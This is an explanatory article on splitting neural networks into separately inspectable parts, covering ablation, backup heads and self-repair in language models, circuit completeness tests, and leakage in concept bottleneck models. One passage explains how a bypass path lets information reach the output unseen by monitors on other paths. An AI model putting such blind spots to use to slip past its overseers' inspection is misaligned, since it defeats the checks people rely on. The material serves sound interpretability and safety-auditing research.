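# Modular and parallel network designs that let parts of an AI system be inspected separately

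## What it takes to inspect one part of a network separately

Modular and parallel network designs divide an AI system into parts that people can examine, test or remove one at a time. Ordinary software mostly works this way already, so a programmer can check one component against its specification without rereading the rest of the program. Neural networks, which nearly all current AI systems use, are harder to divide. Training produces a large set of numbers, and no subset of them has to correspond to a task that a person could name. Some researchers therefore build networks in pieces from the start, or adjust the training so that pieces form. Others divide a trained network and test what still works.

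Inspecting parts separately is appealing partly because a small part is easier to understand than a whole network. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that where they could split a classifier into faithful components, mathematical verification scaled better on the components than on the whole classifier.

A company may also need to remove a copyrighted book or a dangerous skill from a model that has already learned it, and current methods for doing this work poorly. *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (Shi, 2026) describes a test of eight such methods. Almost all of them left statistical traces that would let an outsider tell that the model had once trained on the text, and the methods that erased the most did the most damage to the model's general ability. If the material were in its own module, the operator could leave that module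 out.

A developer who has to show that a system is safe would rather defend several small claims, each with its own evidence, than one large claim. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, often take this form. The benefits of inspecting parts separately depend on the parts being separate in the way the inspector thinks they are.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

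A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its parameters, applies a simple nonlinear rule, and outputs a new list. Each entry in this new list is the output of one neuron, and the values the network computes for a given input are its activations. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones.

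Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. Each MLP block processes every position separately.

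What joins these components is the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. If x₀ is a token's starting vector and f₁ to fₙ are the outputs of the first n components at that position, the stream then holds

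xₙ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

and whatever a component adds stays there until a later component cancels it.

The residual stream makes it hard to study one part alone, because a later head can read what any earlier component wrote, and information can bypass a component by staying in the stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a "direct path" on which a token's starting vector reaches the output scores without going through any layer. This path can capture only which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But every transformer has it, and someone who inspected only the heads and MLP blocks would miss it.

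### Modules, ablations and other routes

A module is a set of parameters, or a whole network, that someone treats as one part of a larger system. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is modular only if its functions are very strongly confined to particular components. The looser definition suits inspection better because it doesn't assume that functions are confined in this way, which still needs to be tested.

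The standard test is ablation, which means switching off a part or replacing its output to see what changes. The choice of replacement matters, and the options include zeros, the part's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zeros because zero has no special meaning inside a network. They generally prefer the last option, usually called activation patching, which tends to keep the network closer to its normal states and lets the experimenter choose exactly which fact to change.

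Other routes through the network can make such tests harder to interpret. A redundant pathway can do the same job as another pathway when that one is gone, so a part may matter even if the network still works without it, and removing the part may not remove the ability. A bypass pathway carries information to the output without passing through the part under inspection, so watching that part may not reveal everything relevant. One connection can be both redundant and a bypass.

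### Separate in structure, separate in function

A part of a network is separate in structure when it has its own weights and few connections to the rest. This does not guarantee that it is separate in function, meaning that it alone does a certain job.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this on about the simplest system that could be called modular. They built two networks of 25 neurons each, showed each one a different handwritten digit, and joined them with a limited number of connections. The correct answer was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could have recognised its own digit and passed the other module a single bit, but training mostly didn't produce this solution.

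The researchers scored structural separation on the standard measure, Q, which runs from 0 to 0.5 for two equal modules. A Q of 0.4 here means about 70 of a possible 625 connections each way between the modules, which looks like a fairly firm division on a wiring diagram. Yet they found only weak specialisation even above 0.4, whether they tried to read digits out of each module, ablated a module, or compared activations while holding one digit fixed. Specialisation climbed steeply only near the maximum. It was weaker still when both modules received both digits, and then it depended mainly on making each module too small to recognise the two digits by itself. These are toy networks, and a large model might behave differently, but they show that structurally separating modules doesn't guarantee that they will specialise in different tasks.

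The converse also fails, because functions can be at least partly separable even when a network's neurons all seem to take part in everything. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested such networks for double dissociation, a criterion from the study of brain injuries. It is met when damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. In networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, they compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires picking the stronger of two stimuli. For one type of network, ablating groups of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00, but ablating subspaces, which are sets of directions that cut across many neurons at once, gave scores between 0.37 and 0.47. (Networks whose neurons did cluster by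 task scored 0.59 to 0.73.) Saha and colleagues report similar separations in pretrained vision and language models, but there the main measure was whether similar items sat close together in a subspace, which is weaker evidence than impairing one ability while sparing another.

Cutting up a network after training can produce parts that aren't really separate. Lee and colleagues divided classifiers into one component per category and required that the reassembled components agree with the original on close calls and that the components use mostly different units. One pruning method, which deletes weights that look unimportant, gave components that disagreed with the original on only 1% of close calls but overlapped by up to 99%. On a news-sorting task, the researchers' own method produced distinct components, but these disagreed with the original on 21% of close calls. Only one of the settings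 they tested met both conditions, a small language model that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves (at most 10% disagreement and 50% overlap), but even the closest failures were not very close to passing.

### Two paths that both look useless

Suppose a network's output is correct whenever path A or path B works. Ablating both paths breaks the output, but ablating either one alone leaves it correct. An inspector who ablates the paths only one at a time would likely conclude, wrongly, that neither matters.

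Now add path C, which runs from the input to the output and skips both A and B.

| Paths switched off | Output with A and B only | Output with C added |
|---|---|---|
| none | correct | correct |
| A | correct | correct |
| B | correct | correct |
| A and B | wrong | correct |

With C in place, even ablating both A and B changes nothing, because C is redundant with them. C also creates a worse problem for an inspector who monitors A and B to catch some piece of information on its way to the output. The information can travel through C instead, so both monitors can record nothing even when they work perfectly.

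Philosophers call the two-path case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a stock example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered with only one of the rocks, so checking whether it would have shattered without a given throw identifies neither throw as a cause. That event can't be replayed, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, in defence of interpretability research, that an experimenter can run a network on the same input as often as she likes, with a different intervention each time.

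It is also useful to run the test backwards, starting with both paths broken and restoring only A. The output recovers, so A is sufficient, and the same is true of B. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the usual method, breaking something in a working run, noising. Denoising finds both inputs when either one is enough (an OR gate). It fails when both are needed (an AND gate), because restoring one leaves the other broken. Noising works better in that case, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two. Experiments in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) support the combination. They looked for circuits, the subsets of parts and connections that carry out a behaviour, and noising alone found less complete circuits than both methods together.

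Some kind of redundancy is common in real models, but Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown strict, simultaneous overdetermination like the toy model's in a large language model. More often, several parts each contribute to the result, so removing one noticeably changes it. Researchers had already documented a related case, preemption, in which a second path stays inactive until the first one fails. Ablating the first part then has some effect, but less than its true contribution, and the backup can be detected only by testing again with the first part ablated.

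### Four questions about any separate part

A part's label is only as reliable as the inputs used to choose it. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which push a model towards naming countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two would look identical, and an inspector could easily swap their labels. Activation patching has the same limit. Swapping "The Colosseum is in" for "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, but it can't find parts that respond the same way to both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

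Inspecting a part separately also requires checking whether any other part does the same job. With two paths, four runs cover every combination. With 100 candidate parts, there are 4,950 pairs and more than 10³⁰ possible combinations, too many to test. Mueller suggests using more varied inputs and interventions, along with a greedy search, which builds up a set of parts step by step. This is sensible, but it leaves most combinations untested, so a report that no backup was found usually reflects how thorough the search was and doesn't establish that no backup exists.

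Information can go around a part unless that part is a causal bottleneck, a point through which everything relevant must pass. As Mueller notes, the entire residual stream between two layers comes close to being one, but it is hard to read because it holds everything at once. Single neurons and attention heads are easier to understand, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be bottlenecks. Much of the case for special architectures is that a designer may be able to build a bottleneck small enough to understand.

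A finding about one part, good or bad, may not hold when that part runs with the others. In the one successful decomposition by Lee and colleagues, the worst single component disagreed with the original network on 51% of close calls, but the assembled classifier disagreed on 5%, because the final answer went to whichever component scored highest and the others made up for the weak one. Strong effects between parts may also fail to combine into a strong overall effect. Mueller borrows the example of a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks, and lives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have been fine without it. Similarly, part A may strongly affect part B, and B may strongly affect the output, while changing A barely affects the output. Mueller advises treating each link as a local fact and chaining links together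 only where B is a bottleneck or A can determine B's state.

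## Backup pathways in ordinary language models

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the first well-documented backup in a language model by accident. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers measured its performance by the gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The gap averaged 3.56.

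### The name-completion circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name is a repeat. Induction heads supply much the same signal by another route, using information from previous token heads. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to steer three name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to into the output. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers guessed that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

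Since three heads did the same job, the search could easily have missed others. To check, the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The logit gap fell by only 5%.

Other heads had started writing "Mary" into the output. The researchers took the eight strongest, using an admittedly arbitrary cut-off, and called them backup name movers. Only four behave much like ordinary name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the last two mostly follow the wrong name. The negative name movers also pushed "Mary" down less than before, and one of them began to push it up. So some of the recovery came from weaker suppression, which mattered a good deal in later work.

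### The completeness test

A circuit that omits the backup heads can still closely match the whole model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested a version without the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few other heads, with the rest of the model ablated. Its logit gap was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Testing a circuit for faithfulness, their term for how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, therefore can't reveal a missing backup.

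Their completeness test removes the same parts from the circuit and from the model, then compares what is left. If F is the average logit gap, M the whole model, C the circuit and K a set of parts from the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and a complete circuit should score low for every possible K. In the two-path network described earlier, a circuit containing only path A fails as soon as K is path A, because the circuit is then empty while the model still works through path B.

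A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, even if each head is treated as a single unit, so the researchers tested only some of them. They tried random sets, then whole classes of heads, then a greedy search for the sets with the worst scores. The first two methods showed that the version without backups was incomplete and suggested that the full circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit gap. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. Their circuit was probably the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time, but it still left out something large that random testing did not find.

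### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way might learn to cope when parts go missing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

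The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with that layer's output on other prompts. They repeated this with 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results.

They then compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also damage later layers that rely on the missing output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20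 contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, also responded to ablations by pushing it down less. In the middle of the network, where both responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth, so ablations still gave the researchers some information. It is odd that training produces this compensation, because nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would reward networks that can do without it, but they call this a conjecture.

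### Direct effect and self-repair

Removing a whole layer is a rather drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single attention heads on ordinary pretraining text and gave a simple measure of how much the rest of the model compensates.

Because the residual stream is a sum of what the components write, the logit of the correct next token is very nearly a sum too. If w is the direction in the stream that raises that logit, and fᵢ is what component i writes, then

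direct effect of i = w · fᵢ

This leaves out any help that the component gives to later components. Self-repair is the part of the logit's change that the head's own direct effect doesn't explain:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on the logit. Ablating the head reduces that effect to roughly zero, a change of −1.0, so the logit would fall by 1.0 if nothing else responded. If the logit falls by only 0.3, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7.

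That 0.7 might mean that the model has a backup, a later head that took over most of the job. But a later neuron might instead always cancel 70% of what the head writes, so that the head's net contribution was only ever the other 30%. Ablating the head also removes the cancellation, so the measure is again 0.7 even though nothing has taken over. Rushing and Nanda call this mechanism anti-erasure. An auditor who wants to know whether an ability survives the loss of a head has to distinguish anti-erasure from a real backup.

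Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, including GPT-2, Llama and Pythia, a family of open models made for research. It affected many heads in later layers, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. On average the repair was partial, leaving a small but noticeable loss. It was also extremely noisy, as the same head could be almost fully compensated for on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the model did better without it. They concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely.

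Part of the effect comes from arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, which gives a smaller divisor S′ and scales up everything that remains. When the ablated head feeds only into this final step, the result is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

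If S is 2% larger than S′, a logit of 10 gains 0.2 from the first term without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get a usable figure and consider it rough.

Anti-erasure came from a small number of neurons on any given token. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. A list of backups compiled on one set of prompts could therefore be badly incomplete for another.

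Their most speculative proposal, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer treats the residual stream as a draft answer and reduces the remaining error. Several heads could then do the same task, and the earliest would normally do it and signal that it is finished. The backup name movers fit this well. They move names in other kinds of text, and they start doing so when they receive the residual stream that the ordinary name movers usually read. However, induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have such backups, so the hypothesis covers at best some of what a model does.

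### Measurements in newer models

These results come from models that are at least three years old. Two studies from 2026 measured compensation in somewhat newer models and also changed the explanation of how it works.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like self-repair is already present before anyone ablates anything. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to judge factual statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers shifted those neurons gradually from their normal value towards the value they take on the opposite statement, and measured how later components responded. If λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value, they expected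 the contribution of a later component r to follow

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

where ownᵣ and γᵣ are constants. A dormant backup would give a flat line that rises once the signal gets weak enough. A component that constantly opposes the signal gives a straight line with a negative slope, and its opposition fades in proportion as the signal does.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the responses at two values in between fairly well. In the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

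This is good evidence against the usual picture of backups that switch on when needed, at least for these components, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general. The researchers selected components whose weights visibly concerned words for truth and falsity, they studied one task at a single answer token, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't follow the rule. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's findings would suggest. However, removing a head often shortens the residual stream, and changing a neuron's value doesn't necessarily do so.

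Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether compensation changes with model size. They used the name-completion task again, on six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and measured how much of the loss reached the output. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected backup heads at their normal outputs, and again while also holding the heads that suppress the retrieved name. All figures below are in logits, and a negative loss means the model favoured the right name more strongly than before the ablation.

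| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with suppression heads held fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, ablating heads that clearly help with the task slightly improved the answers, so someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads were useless or even harmful. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, over half of the loss from ablation reached the output. Much of this difference comes from suppression heads, which normally cancel about a quarter of the logit gap in the 410M model but about 5% in the 12B model. The smaller model therefore has more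 suppression that can weaken when the helpful heads are ablated, which offsets their loss.

The larger models still have backups. Holding the selected backup heads fixed in the 12B model raised the loss by 0.30 logits. But 34 heads accounted for 90% of the positive response in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model. An ablation in a larger model may therefore be less misleading about whether a part matters, but a complete list of its backups is harder to compile.

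Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second family, OPT, although all the evidence for it comes from one task built from sentence templates. The share restored depends on more than size, since the 6.9B model recovered about a third of its loss while DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model recovered about 70% on factual prompts. The results don't settle whether Ahmad and colleagues are right. The suppression fits their account, but the rest of the measured response combines heads that compensate with neurons that merely stop opposing the answer.

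*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, September 2026) covers larger and newer models, but it tests damage to the prompt rather than to the model. Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences, and examined when five models of up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, still answered correctly. Restoring normal activations at the damaged words helped most in early layers. In later layers, restoring them at undamaged words mattered more, and by the last layers, nearly all of the effect was at the final position.

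Garg and Beck describe this as related to but distinct from self-repair. They ablated heads only in small attention-only models they had trained on number sequences. Accuracy stayed close to normal when they removed up to all eight heads in one layer, but this is an average over the layers they targeted, so it could hide a larger drop for a particular layer.

Researchers have directly measured self-repair in open models from as late as 2024, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of these studies ablated parts of a current frontier model. The Pythia trend gives some reason to expect weaker compensation in much bigger models, but that is a long extrapolation from one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters.

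### What a null result leaves open

An ablation that has little effect can easily mislead an auditor. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still completed the names well when they removed any single MLP block after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all of them after the first.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for mapping circuits, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. Partial compensation will therefore rarely push an important head below the threshold for inclusion. This reasoning is reasonable for a researcher who wants to find the main mechanism, but it does little to support a safety claim that a model can't do something, because minor routes also matter for that claim.

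One remedy is joint ablation, or removing several parts at once. As the backup name movers illustrate, researchers can ablate the parts already known to matter, search again for whatever now affects the output, add those parts to the set, and repeat until the behaviour fails. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reverse test, removing groups of heads from language models and then putting them back. Across 54 such groups, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly with the heads removed, 5.5 with the best single head restored, and 8 with all of them restored, close to the intact models' 8.5. For most of the larger groups, though, the researchers tried only eight heads individually.

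Path patching measures what a part contributes while keeping later heads from compensating. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the name movers. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three random names, and saved all the activations. They ran the normal sentence again, giving one head its output from the random-name version and freezing every other head at its normal output. From this run they saved the value that reached a chosen destination, such as another head's input or the end of the residual stream. In a last run on the normal sentence, they inserted the saved value at that destination and let everything after it run as usual.

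When path patching targets the end of the residual stream, backup heads cannot respond, so the result includes a name mover's full contribution. In their version, the MLP blocks and LayerNorm still react, so rescaling and neurons that stop opposing the head can still compensate. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching over ablating whole components, and also suggest freezing LayerNorm during ablations. Neither precaution shows whether the model would keep the ability without the head. An auditor can determine that only by removing the head together with its possible replacements.

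Nobody can try every combination of parts, as the earlier count for 100 parts showed. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, a search with no known starting part would have to cover about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of eleven to find the three name movers and eight backups. In the 12B Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues counted 389 heads involved in retrieving names for this task alone. Searching outwards from a known part takes much less computation, but it finds only the backups that respond when that part is ablated on the prompts the auditor used.

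## Concept bottleneck models and the channels around the bottleneck

A designer can build a network around a bottleneck that people can read, instead of searching a finished network for backups. A concept bottleneck model first turns its input into scores for concepts with ordinary names, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", and then computes its answer from those scores alone.

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor g maps an input x to a list of concept scores ĉ = g(x), usually between 0 and 1. A label predictor f then maps the scores to an answer, f(ĉ). The label predictor is often a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each possible answer. Training needs examples labeled with both concepts and answers. The standard test set, CUB, is a collection of bird photographs that covers 200 species and has 112 yes-or-no attributes for each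 picture.

Suppose the model mistakes a crow for a gull, and its score for "black wings" is 0.1. Someone who looks at the photograph can change the score to 1 and rerun the label predictor, which will probably stop answering "gull". Researchers call this an intervention. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that an intervention can also supply a hint, as when a radiologist tells the model about bone spurs before it processes an X-ray. Interventions can also test the model, because if correct concept values don't improve its answers, the label predictor probably isn't using the concepts as their names suggest.

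### Three ways to train the two parts

Designers can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or together. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) sets out these options as follows, where c is the true concept values, y is the true answer, and L_c and L_y are the errors in predicting c and y.

| Training | Concept predictor minimises | Label predictor minimises |
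|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) | the same sum, at the same time |

An independently trained label predictor sees only true concept values during training, so it can't learn to exploit quirks in the concept predictor's scores, but it also isn't trained on the imperfect scores it receives in use. Sequential training lets the label predictor exploit any extra information in the scores, but doesn't train the concept predictor to add more. Joint training pushes the concept predictor to add such information, because anything in the scores that helps predict the label lowers the total error. λ sets the weight of the concept error in that total, and at λ = 0 training doesn't push the scores to match the concepts they are named after.

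Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model's accuracy did not fall, but the second's was 67 percentage points below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. The second model's scores had carried information besides the concepts, which neither its concept accuracy nor its answer accuracy had revealed.

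### Measuring leakage

That extra information is leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after learning the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the model's scores. If the scores add no information about the answer beyond the true concepts, the two are equal and leakage is zero.

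Take a model with one concept, "has wings", and two equally common species, gulls and terns. Every bird in the data has wings, but the score is always 0.9 for a gull and 0.8 for a tern. Knowing that a bird has wings leaves two equally likely species:

H(y | c) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

The score determines the species, so H(y | ĉ, c) = 0 and leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information needed to identify the species. A label predictor that outputs "gull" above 0.85 and "tern" below it is always right. Concept accuracy is also perfect, since both scores are above 0.5 and count as "yes", but a person who reads "wings: yes" for every bird learns nothing about how the model distinguishes the species. An intervention that sets a tern's wing score to 1, the true value, makes the model classify it as a gull.

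Nobody can compute these entropies exactly in a real model, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate the leakage by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores, then comparing their errors. On synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimate fell in nearly every setting as they reduced the leakage. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The method is probably better for comparing models than for showing that a model has no leakage, because a weak classifier can fail to find information that the label predictor uses.

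Parisini and colleagues instead compare how much each score reveals about the answer with how much the true concept would reveal. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this measure and the accuracy lost under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. They separately measure how much the scores reveal about one another, since a "beak" score might also carry information about wings. Their main measure considers one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when scores are combined, much as ablating one path at a time misses a backup path.

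### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

If a model gets its accuracy from the meaning of its concepts, replacing them with irrelevant ones should make it much less accurate. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested this with CLIP, a pretrained model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors of 512 numbers, with similar vectors for related pictures and phrases. Each concept's score was the similarity between the picture's vector and the vector for the concept's phrase, and only the layers after these scores needed training. For the irrelevant concepts, they drew phrases at random from a dictionary.

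On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks, an ordinary concept bottleneck model that used 60 random phrases as its concepts was right 89.20% of the time. Two models with sensible concepts scored 90.93% and 91.15%, so sensible concepts raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

This happens because each score is a measurement of the same 512 numbers. Sixty arbitrary measurements preserve much of the picture's vector, and the label predictor can combine them in whatever way separates the categories. As the number of concepts approaches 512, the predictor can recover nearly all of the vector, whatever the concepts are called. The experiment shows that high accuracy is very weak evidence that models with sensible concepts use the concepts' meaning, though it doesn't prove that they don't. The effect depends on the task. Random phrases lowered accuracy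 by about 13 points on the bird photographs, where telling species apart requires finer distinctions.

### Hard concepts and hierarchies

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. The gull and the tern then both get 1, which removes the leak. Researchers call the rounded scores hard concepts and the unrounded scores soft concepts. Parisini and colleagues treat models with hard concepts and independent training as free of leakage by definition.

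Hard concepts, which are scored only yes or no, can still leak information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 finding by Anita Mahinpei and colleagues that adding meaningless hard concepts can raise a model's accuracy. Each score can carry up to one bit, so eight of them can form 256 patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. Whether the label predictor learns such a code depends mostly on how it is trained. If it has seen only true concept values, it can't have learned one, even if the concept predictor's mistakes happen to contain one.

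Wang and Paschke's remedy is to split the bottleneck into a tree. To classify a cat, the model might first choose animals over vehicles, then domesticated animals, then cat. Each decision has its own small set of concepts, so the concepts for vehicles have little influence on the choice between a cat and a dog. They compared trees with four decision points against ordinary "flat" models with the same total number of concepts. The flat and tree models with sensible concepts took their concepts from the same candidate list.

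| Dataset | Flat, random | Flat, sensible | Tree, random | Tree, sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 76.46% | 91.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 62.00% | 72.29% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 79.15% | 84.62% | 72.76% | 84.60% |
| CUB (birds) | 52.23% | 65.13% | 47.08% | 65.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.78% | 69.86% | 64.89% | 70.79% |

The tree loses almost no accuracy with sensible concepts and does clearly worse with random ones. On CIFAR-10, it also used about 7 concepts per category, compared with about 57 for the flat models, so its decisions are much easier to read. But its 76% accuracy with random concepts is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. When Wang and Paschke gave each of the four decision points as many random phrases as the whole flat model had, the tree's accuracy closely followed the flat model's. So the tree increases the number of meaningless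 concepts a model needs, roughly in proportion to the number of decision points, but doesn't rule out leakage. It also doesn't guarantee that a concept is in the picture. In one case, the tree model listed "orange streaks" for a belted kingfisher that had none.

Sun and colleagues replaced the trained label predictor with a fixed table that lists which concepts belong to which category, so a category's total is the sum of its concepts' scores. If gulls and terns both list wings, the wing score adds the same amount to both totals, whether it is 0.9 or 0.8, so the trick from the earlier example fails. Their model scored 85.98% on the bird photographs and 89.22% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.41% and 88.80% for a classifier with direct access to the underlying features.

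Their title says that this eliminates leakage, which is doubtful. They trained the concept predictor to mark only the concepts that the table lists for the picture's true category. A score for "pointed beak" could therefore come to mean "the table lists a pointed beak for this species", whether or not the beak is visible, which would count as leakage under Makonnen and colleagues' definition. The paper's test might well miss it. The test removes the most important concepts first and counts a fast drop in accuracy as a sign of little leakage, but accuracy would also drop fast in a model that encoded the category in a few scores.

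### Side channels

All these remedies assume that the list of concepts is good enough for the task, and often it isn't. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describe. A model without leakage will therefore recommend the wrong treatment for some patients, while a jointly trained one may encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade.

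Designers can instead give the missing information its own route, called a side channel. The label predictor then computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a second representation of the input that is not tied to any concept. In the terms used earlier, a side channel is a bypass pathway added on purpose. It may be a set of unnamed neurons, a single number added to the final score, or a pair of vectors for each concept. In some models, it selects which of several learned rules to apply to the concepts.

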